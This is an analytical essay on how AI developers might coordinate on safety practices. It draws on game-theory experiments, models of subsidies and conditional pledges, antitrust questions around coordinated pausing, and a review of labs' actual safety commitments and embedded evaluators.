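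The students waiting in Weber's experiment could not harm the pair who were playing, but AI developers outside a small group of adopters keep competing with it. If two of 12 developers adopt a practice with s = 6, each of them loses about 3.1 a year until others join. The group can grow as Weber describes only if its members can bear that loss or compete mainly with each other.

### Uncertain payoffs and revisable announcements

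Players in the minimum-effort game know the payoffs exactly. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, studied groups of 15 in a game modelled on a currency attack. Each player chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough others also chose it. The reward for the risky option varied between decisions, and when it was higher, fewer players were needed for it to succeed. In some sessions everyone saw the reward, while in others each player saw only a private, slightly inaccurate signal of it.

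As the theory of global games assumes, most players took the risky option when the reward was above some cutoff and the safe payment when it was below. Their cutoffs were typically lower than the theory predicts, falling between the global-game solution and the payoff-dominant one. In the running example, the payoff-dominant cutoff is s = 0 and the global-game cutoff is s = 5, so these players would adopt at s = 6 and might well adopt at s = 4. When all players saw the same reward, they coordinated on the risky option a little more readily, if anything. This public information did not cause the erratic outcomes that multiple equilibria would allow.

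These players did better than those in the large minimum-effort groups, perhaps because one timid person could not ruin the result for everyone. The comparison suggests that the number of holdouts a practice can tolerate may matter as much as its average payoff.

According to Weber, communication helps small groups coordinate in the minimum-effort game, but large groups still find it difficult. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) made communication gradually binding. Players announced an effort level, and during a countdown each got chances at random moments to revise it. A player's last announcement before time ran out became their actual choice. An early announcement committed a player only slightly, because there would probably be another chance to change it, but one made close to the deadline was almost final.

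Theory predicts that this procedure leads everyone to the highest effort, for a reason similar to Gale's. A player who announces a higher effort while others still have time to respond can expect them to follow, and takes little risk because the player can still lower it. In the experiment, players coordinated better and earned more than under several kinds of non-binding communication. This result is the most direct laboratory support for the claim that commitment can overcome the fear of going first. The procedure required a fixed deadline, announcements that everyone could see and an experimenter who enforced the final one, none of which AI developers have by default.

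### Committed minorities

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli, 2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired members named a picture and were rewarded if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always gave the same alternative. Smaller minorities usually failed, but when confederates made up about 25 percent of the group, most of the others switched.

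The two names were equally good, so a player who knew everyone's habits would switch only if more than half of the group used the new one. A quarter was enough because players learned from a limited number of recent meetings. By chance, some of them met members of the committed minority several times in a row, switched to the new name and made it more common for the rest. In theory, the tipping size depends on how many past meetings people remember, so 25 percent does not apply to every group.

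The naming experiment is a poor guide to AI developers for other reasons as well. Its participants had no stake in which name won and paid nothing to change, and the confederates didn't care what they earned. If two of six laboratories committed to a practice with s = 4, each would lose 4 a year. Each of the other four would see two of its five rivals adopt the practice, a share of 40 percent, which is below its tipping share of 60 percent. Laboratories also know who their rivals are, so a chance run of encounters would not mislead them.

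### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) is closer to the subject. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people on the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

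Only a company that won or tied for first place could suffer a disaster, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a disaster was the share of rounds the company had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment. These maximums produce different games. The table gives expected earnings over a race of average length for players who are always safe or always unsafe, and the share of unsafe choices participants made from the second round on.

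| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Tipping share for safety | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | none, unsafe play always pays more | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 3% | 56% |

At the two higher risks, 60 and 90 percent, the simplified game is a stag hunt. Risk dominance favours unsafe play at 60 percent, because a player would have to be at least 68 percent sure that the rival will play safe for safe play to be the better choice. At 90 percent, it overwhelmingly favours safety. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that the higher risk would make people play more safely, but participants didn't behave differently in the two cases. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among six gambles,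 didn't predict how they played either.

Unsafe play was significantly more common at 10 percent than at either higher level. But the experimenters added the 10 percent treatment later, after the first results did not match their model, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. About 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. Nationality did not significantly predict unsafe play, but the comparison is still weaker than one between groups assigned at random at the same time.

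Looking for other patterns, the experimenters found that a participant whose rival had just played unsafely was more likely to do the same, with odds between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high depending on the statistical model. Strategic complements would produce this pattern. But part of the association may arise because some pairs are less safe than others throughout. In the kind of analysis the experimenters had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own overall level of safety, the odds were only about a third higher after a rival played unsafely, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

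The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players were safe, each additional step ahead of the rival lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out the participant's first choice (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, players who are ahead choose unsafely slightly more often, if anything.

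The rules also give a trailing player an unusual reason to be unsafe. Only winners run any risk, so a player who expects to lose can safely collect the higher payments for unsafe development. In reality, a trailing developer can still cause a disaster that harms the leading one.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 paper with Fernández Domingos and Han among its authors, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models differed from each other far more than the human average moved between treatments:

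| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose it in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to risk, making unsafe choices 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level.

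Players with similar averages can also choose in different ways. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but its rival's previous move, the best predictor of what people did, did little to predict its next choice. Claude Sonnet 5, like people, reacted mainly to its rival, although it made unsafe choices much less often. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found that 87 percent of them fell into eleven common patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into just three. A population of identical models would therefore lack the variation that lets some players adopt a safety practice first and others follow.

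They also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two smallest OpenAI models and no people. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But these races don't isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions, and there was no matching two-player condition.

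The effect of trailing depended on the model and its instructions. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafely in 33 percent of its decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it led or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87 and 84 percent. When the instructions gave GPT-5-nano's company a risk-loving executive, the leaders were less safe than the companies behind them. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may be a selection effect, since a company that often plays unsafely is more likely to get ahead.

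Replacing the most cautious executive in the instructions with the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points across the models tested for this. Pham and colleagues also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but a plausible choice doesn't show that a model understood the options.

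*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written scenarios about AI risks, each a two-player game played once. In the 317 stag hunts, which the paper relates to the adoption of safe practices, models chose the jointly best action 57 percent of the time on average, ranging from 20 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. Five models cooperated more often in prisoner's dilemmas than in stag hunts, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, cooperated in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 70 percent of stag hunts. Incentives do not easily explain this pattern. The models may have learned to recognise the prisoner's dilemma as a test of cooperation.

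### From participants to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two race participants who were always unsafe could each expect to earn about £1 less than two who were always safe. A company that could lose billions would study its options more carefully, so it may not share the participants' indifference to whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. It seems more likely to share their tendency to answer a rival's unsafe choice with an unsafe choice, because careful calculation would often give it the same reason to do so.

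Participants in these experiments could also repeat their choices and see the results sooner than a laboratory might. Weber's students could try again within minutes, and a bad period cost them cents. The race participants played only one race, which usually ended within about ten rounds, but they saw their rival's choice after every round. A laboratory may wait a year to learn whether a competitor has kept a promise, so it has fewer chances to build trust than the students did. However, it has time to negotiate a contract, which the students could not do.

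The number of players matters most for practices that a single holdout can defeat. In minimum-effort games, coordination went from occasional success in groups of three to complete failure in groups of nine, and the number of leading frontier AI laboratories is roughly in that range. Results from pairs, including the race experiment with human players, may therefore overstate how well these laboratories would coordinate on such practices.

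Students and online workers also decide alone, while a company's choice depends on managers, lawyers and investors who may disagree. Language models are no closer to companies in this respect, and a one-sentence instruction can change their behaviour more than any difference in payoffs. The race experiments with both people and models leave out harm to others, so they cannot show whether players would hold back to prevent a shared catastrophe.

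## Ways to move a population to the safe standard

With s = 4 and k = 10, universal adoption would earn every developer 4 a year, but non-adoption is risk dominant. A government could pay developers to adopt the practice or penalise those that don't. Developers could also make their promises conditional on each other's, and an authority that knows more than they do could influence what they expect. Some of these instruments are expensive, and the cheaper ones depend more on what developers believe about each other.

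### Subsidies and penalties

Risk dominance favours adoption once s exceeds 5, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 a year to every adopter is enough. Heijmans derives the exact amount for players who see the payoffs with small private errors. In the running example, getting everyone to adopt whenever s is above a chosen level L takes a subsidy of

k/2 - L

which is 1 when L is 4. A lone adopter would still lose 5 a year. But each developer knows that the subsidy makes its rivals slightly more willing to adopt, which makes adopting safer for it too, and this in turn encourages the rivals further. The effect depends on every developer knowing that the others have the same offer.

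Developers that look ahead may need a subsidy of more than 1. In Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner's model, with one chance a year to revise, patient developers (r = 0.1) start adopting the practice only if s is above 5.24. Since s is 4 without a subsidy, this takes a subsidy of 1.24. They also drop the practice after everyone has adopted it if s falls below 4.76, so the government would have to keep paying at least 0.76 a year. Impatient developers (r = 1) need a subsidy of 2.67 to start, but once more than 80 percent have adopted, they continue without one, so a temporary subsidy could be enough.

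A penalty of 1 on developers that stay out has the same effect on incentives as a subsidy of 1, and nobody pays it if everyone adopts. But if adoption fails, every developer pays the penalty. A penalty also requires legal power over all the developers that matter, some of which may be in other countries.

A policymaker can also design a subsidy that disappears as adoption grows. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans 2022) describes network subsidies that correct the whole externality from network effects but cost the policymaker nothing in equilibrium. In the running example, a fund could promise to repay each adopter's losses to holdouts, k(1 - x). An adopter would then gain 4 a year whatever its rivals did, so all would adopt and the fund would pay nothing. But the fund has to be able to pay if some developers hold out. If only five of ten adopted, it would owe each adopter about 5.6 a year.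 It would also have to distinguish business lost to holdouts from business lost for other reasons.

The timing of a subsidy offer also matters. Heijmans assumes that the government commits to a subsidy before it learns anything about s. If it first studies the developers' costs and then announces a large subsidy, developers may infer that the practice is expensive. Heijmans notes that such inferences can bring back multiple equilibria.

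### Whom to pay

An equal subsidy of 1 relies on developers being slightly unsure of the payoffs. If they all knew that s was exactly 4, they could still all stay out, because each would lose 5 by adopting alone. To rule this out, a government has to make adoption the best choice for at least one developer whatever the others do, and then for each further developer, given that the earlier ones will adopt.

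Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) and later work by Bernstein and Winter study offers of this kind, known as divide and conquer. The government ranks the developers and offers each one just enough to make it adopt if everyone ranked above it adopts and everyone below it stays out. With ten developers, the first needs 6 a year. The second needs 4.9, since it counts on one of its nine rivals adopting. The sixth needs only 0.4. The last four would adopt without payment, and the government could even charge them for adopting, up to 4 a year for the last.

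| Scheme for ten developers, s = 4 | Yearly cost if all adopt | Does it still work if everyone knows s exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to each of six developers | 36 | yes |
| Ranked offers, from 6 down to 0.4 | 19.3 | yes |
| Ranked offers, with charges on the last four | 10 | yes |
| 1 to every developer | 10 | no |

In practice, each payment has to be slightly larger, since these amounts only make developers indifferent. The last two schemes cost the same, which agrees with Heijmans's general result that the cost of his equal scheme converges to that of the cheapest unequal one when players are alike. The ranked scheme with charges is more reliable but treats identical companies very differently, and a government might find it hard to justify charging a company for being safe.

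Ranked offers also have to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and an unexpected offer doesn't change what its recipient believes about the others' offers. For example, a developer ranked sixth accepts an offer of 0.4 only because it knows five rivals have better offers.

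Developers may also differ in how much they lose to holdouts. Suppose one of two developers has s = 4 and k = 10, and the other has s = 2 and k = 5. Both have a tipping share of 0.6, and adoption is risk-dominant only if the two shares add up to less than 1. A subsidy of 1 lowers the first developer's tipping share by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2. Bringing the sum down to 1 therefore costs the government 2 if it pays the first developer but only 1 if it pays the second. The government would have to pay the second developer 3 to make adoption its best choice whatever the first does.

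Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, prove a general version of this result for a large, varied population: subsidies do the most good when they go to players whose participation matters a great deal to others but who depend little on others' participation. Shopping malls do this when they give large rent discounts to department stores, which bring in customers for the smaller shops but need few of theirs. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds a related order for ranked offers, which in the running example starts with the developers that have the lowest k.

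In AI, the best candidate for a subsidy might be a large company that sells its models mainly to users of its other products. It would lose few customers by adopting the safe standard first, and its adoption would reassure many rivals. However, voters may object to paying one of the richest companies in the industry.

### Pledges that bind only when enough sign

Developers can avoid the loss from going first, without outside money, by signing a pledge that takes effect only when a stated number have signed. With ten developers and s = 4, six adopters would each lose 0.4 a year if the others stayed out, compared with nobody adopting, while seven would each gain 0.7 and ten would each gain 4. A pledge that requires seven signatures therefore leaves no signatory worse off, because it has no effect until enough developers have signed for each of them to gain.

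Signing is then at least as good as not signing, whatever the others do. But nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because one signature out of the seven required changes nothing. A small cost of signing makes this outcome more likely. If lawyers and board meetings cost the equivalent of 0.2 a year, a developer will sign a pledge that needs all ten signatures only if it thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that the other nine will sign. If each of them signs independently with probability 0.7, that chance is only 4 percent. If the pledge needs seven signatures instead, the chance that enough others sign is 73 percent.

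Requiring fewer signatures works less well when the problem is free-riding. In the earlier example, the practice had no private benefit and cost each developer 8 a year, and universal adoption reduced the shared risk by an amount worth 20 to each. If the pledge needs all ten signatures, each developer gains 12 if everyone signs and nothing otherwise, so it signs if it expects the others to. If the pledge needs only seven and exactly seven sign, each signatory gains 6 while each developer that stays out gains 14, so every developer would prefer that seven others sign.

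A pledge that takes effect only if every developer signs makes each signature decisive, but it becomes less useful as the number of developers grows. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that an organiser who can make each agent's terms depend on the others' responses can reach an efficient outcome. With many agents and some noise, however, no single agent's response makes a noticeable difference. If each of a thousand developers had a 1 percent chance of accidentally failing to sign, a unanimous pledge would almost never take effect.

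Counting signatures can also mislead when developers differ in size. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one large laboratory would take half of the business an adopter can lose. If every small developer signs but the large laboratory doesn't, each signatory loses 1 a year (4 - 5). The pledge should therefore count market share or name the laboratories that have to sign. But a laboratory whose signature is required can demand concessions, such as a weaker test.

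Existing offers are less precise than a full conditional pledge. In a statement discussed in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it does not specify these itself. Its statement is still closer to a conditional pledge than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on all laboratories to pause for six months. None did, and Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

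### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more detailed conditional commitment. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. Developers would resume only after someone had investigated the problem and the models had met a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

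Because the pause covers rivals too, a developer that reports a dangerous result doesn't lose customers to them. The agreement also burdens developers mainly when a model fails a test, so joining may burden them less than a permanent slowdown would. Participants can't publish the weights of frontier models, because they couldn't restrict access to those models later.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assesses how each would fare under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade.

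| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | public pressure | whistleblowers and the public | low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | a contract with penalties | the other developers | high |
| Mutual auditor | separate contracts with one auditor | the auditor | lower, but still present |
| Legal requirement | a statute | a regulator | largely disappears |

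American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint promise to stop releasing products could count as one. Even a court that weighed the benefits might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic AI risks more leniently, but a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of triple damages if it loses and years of litigation even if it wins.

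The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement. In the running example, an expected legal cost of 1 a year for each signatory would reduce the gain from a full pledge from 4 to 3 and raise the smallest number of signatories that makes the pledge worthwhile from seven to eight. A developer that adopts the practice independently doesn't face this cost, so the law discourages joint adoption, which is the kind that avoids the first mover's loss.

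According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for limited collaboration. American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidelines in February 2026. CEI, an American think tank, responded by proposing explicit protection for collaboration on AI safety and security. New guidelines would reduce legal uncertainty, but Felstead points out that they wouldn't bind state attorneys general, who can also sue.

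Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it offers independent tests and has a realistic chance of adoption. They expect developers to accept it only if they trust the auditor and their main competitors also take part. Using several auditors would give developers more choice but make it harder to agree on what counts as failure, and a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Under the pausing agreement, a developer may be able to pay the contractual penalty and carry on, so the penalty has to exceed what it would gain by doing so.

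### Promised information

Koh and colleagues propose a policy in *Informational Puts* that costs no money, since the authority only promises to release mostly encouraging information if adoption falters. The policy is named after a put option, which protects its owner against a fall in price.

The model assumes identical players who all see the current adoption share and the same public information. It also assumes a possible state in which even a lone adopter would gain. In the following example, that state is s = 12.

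Suppose that s is either 2 or 12, and developers give 12 a 20 percent chance, so they expect 4 on average. Everyone has adopted, r is 0.1 and q is 1. If developers expected s to be above 4.76, each would keep the practice even if all the others dropped it as soon as they could. The authority's plan builds on this fact:

1. Suppose first that developers expect s to be 4.7. If they start to leave, the authority releases a signal that raises this to 4.8 with a probability of 95 percent and lowers it to 2.8 otherwise.
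2. A developer thinking of leaving knows that if others leave too, the signal will very probably bring them back, so it stays.
3. Now suppose that developers expect s to be 4.6. A similar signal would very probably raise this to 4.7, where everyone stays, so they stay at 4.6 as well.
4. The same argument works for 4.5 and, after enough steps, for 4.

With the promise, continued adoption is the only equilibrium, whereas without it patient developers would abandon the practice at s = 4. Koh and colleagues prove that the fastest possible rise in adoption is the only equilibrium as long as players would want to adopt if everyone else adopted as fast as possible. In this case, the authority in their main model never has to release anything.

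The signals cannot all be encouraging, because developers who understand how the authority chooses what to release will believe it only if its good and bad news average out to what they already thought. If a bad signal might end adoption for good, the authority would have a reason to break its promise when the time came to release it. Koh and colleagues remove that reason by keeping the bad news mild enough that adoption can still recover.

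When few developers have adopted the standard, the authority can't bring in the rest by staying silent. If 20 percent have adopted, adopting is worthwhile only if developers expect s to be at least 4.19, even if everyone joins at the first chance. Since developers expect only 4, the authority has to release a strong signal at once. The signal can raise their expectations to 4.19 with a probability of at most 91 percent, and otherwise they learn that s is 2. If the authority waits six months while adopters leave, the share falls to 12 percent and the highest possible chance of success falls to 77 percent. If no one has adopted at the start, that chance is 62 percent.

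An AI regulator could perhaps get the evidence it needs about s from insurers' claims records. But developers would also have to trust each other to reason correctly after events that, under the theory, will not occur. Koh and colleagues extend the result to finite populations, but the shortfall they allow for shrinks only with the ninth root of the number of players. Halving the shortfall takes 512 times as many players, so the result provides little assurance for six laboratories.

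### What has to be verified

These instruments need different kinds of monitoring. The information policy requires only an accurate measure of the overall adoption share, because the authority responds to that share and not to individual developers. Subsidies and pledges require tracking what each developer has done, and for pledges it is most important to track the largest developers.

Heijmans's analysis of unobserved effort gives an idea of the value of knowing which developers have adopted the safe standard. If the government can't tell, it can only reward all developers when the overall result is good, for example after a year without a serious incident. Suppose that each adoption makes such a year 2 percentage points more likely. The government then has to promise each developer 50 for every good year to match the incentive of a subsidy of 1. For ten developers, it has to promise 500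 for every good year, compared with 10 in subsidies.

Verification also has to be accurate about developers who comply. Suppose a developer could secretly skip the practice, save 3 a year, and still be rewarded by customers. If an auditor catches half of all violators and wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest developers, the penalty has to be at least 3/(0.5 - 0.05), or about 6.7, to deter this. An honest developer then loses an average of 0.33 a year to false accusations, which lowers s and makes joining less attractive. If the auditor catches 90 percent of violators, a penalty of about 3.5 is enough, and that loss falls by almost half. Better detection can therefore replace harsher punishment, if it comes early enough for rivals to respond.

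Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. An auditor with access to the models can also confirm a developer's compliance without revealing its commercial secrets to rivals. Such checks are more useful than a public register of promises, which shows only who has agreed to follow the practice.

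### Incumbents and weak rules

A common standard may protect the companies that are already large. A fixed cost of evaluation would burden small companies most, and established ones could choose an expensive test for that reason. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), which discusses the withdrawn antitrust guidelines, similarly argues that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most because they can't afford to analyse every collaboration separately. The firm wants legal protection for collaborations to depend partly on the participants' market power. As a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, it has a financial interest in this, and its complaint is about legal uncertainty, not safety rules.

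The running example suggests that helping start-ups with the cost of testing is both fairer and more effective than subsidizing large laboratories, provided the start-ups would still gain from universal adoption. Suppose that five large laboratories have s = 7 and five start-ups have s = 1, because testing costs the start-ups more relative to their size. The average is still 4, so a subsidy of slightly more than 10 in total can make universal adoption the selected outcome. Everyone adopts if the start-ups receive the subsidy, but if the large laboratories receive it, only they adopt.

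A start-up with a negative s loses from the standard even when everyone follows it. Alaga and Schuett would apply their scheme only to frontier models, which would exempt most developers. An exemption is safe as long as the exempt companies' models are much less capable, but adopters still lose business to these companies, just as they do to holdouts.

The other danger is that everyone adopts a poor rule. Heijmans gives the example of light-water reactors, which the US Navy's Captain Hyman Rickover preferred. They came to dominate nuclear power, although later evidence favoured two technologies he already knew about. Large subsidies make this mistake more likely. With a subsidy of 5, developers adopt whenever s is above 0, which is when they would privately gain from universal adoption. With a subsidy of 7, they also adopt a practice that leaves each of them 1 a year worse off even when all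 follow it. The larger subsidy may be worth paying if the practice prevents disasters, but not if the test misses the dangers it is supposed to find.

Coordinated pausing with a mutual auditor reduces this danger, because the auditor updates the tests with input from developers. A narrow agreement is also harder to misuse. Felstead supports an antitrust exception only if its conditions prevent ordinary collusion. An agreement to pause after a failed independent test gives companies less opportunity to collude than general permission to discuss release dates.

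## What AI developers have adopted so far

Outsiders can more easily find out which AI developers have announced a safety practice than which have carried it out. Companies publish their pledges, but most of what outsiders know about whether they keep them comes from the companies themselves, from journalists, or from evaluators whose access the companies control.

### Pledges made together

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere had agreed to safety commitments. They promised accountable governance and openness about how they handle risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

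Many companies have signed a promise to stop when safeguards are inadequate. The signatures are weak evidence of how many would stop if it meant large losses, because the promise requires nothing of a company until it faces an extreme case, and each company judges for itself whether it has.

Developers have a mixed record on promises that burden them immediately. At the Bletchley summit, before the Seoul summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter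 AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute announced both agreements on the same day, so neither company publicly went first.

A year later, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes. This gave each company direct evidence about its rival's work. But the tests covered only public models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was not yet available.

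### Pausing without adequate safeguards

In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic describes it as the first policy of its kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing, and that they name the bodies that decide.

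Mengesha also describes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha welcomes the conditional form but objects that the provision only relaxes commitments. The provision limits what Anthropic can lose to a careless rival, but it makes Anthropic's safeguards depend on the least careful developer rather than on the share of developers that adopt them. If five rivals each have an independent 10 percent chance of passing the threshold without safeguards, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

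In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, "I would prefer that." Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, but the remarks did not commit either company to anything.

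A month later, Anthropic weakened its own commitment. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The timing doesn't reveal the reason. Anthropic may have expected its rivals to press ahead, leaving it to pause alone, which is the worst outcome for a developer, or it may have come to value speed more.

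Anthropic later offered to slow down if its rivals did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, calls this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first is a worry about holdouts and would disappear if every developer paused, but the other two would remain. If those two are decisive, Anthropic's private gain from a full pause is negative even when everyone else has paused, and no number of adopters would persuade it to join. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who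 follows the industry closely, asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

Amodei supports slowing down, and Anthropic has taken two small steps without waiting for rivals. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the running example, he is claiming that k is large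 even for a short delay.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its preparations are complete. But Tech Trenches points out that the company's stock-market filing in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This makes the claim more credible than an essay alone would. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news appeared, but this may not mean investors thought the delay would cost the company little, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

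ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take twelve months would take six, or about seven and a half with a six-week delay.

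### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The idea of embedding evaluators spread faster. On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for making any commitment to a slower pace verifiable, and he did not make it conditional on what rivals did. The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "we will do the same".

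On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would fund the work directly and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

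The companies and the evaluators then negotiated over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information. The access that lets an embedded evaluator verify a company's safety claims can also expose what the company most wants to hide from competitors, a drawback that the running example leaves out.

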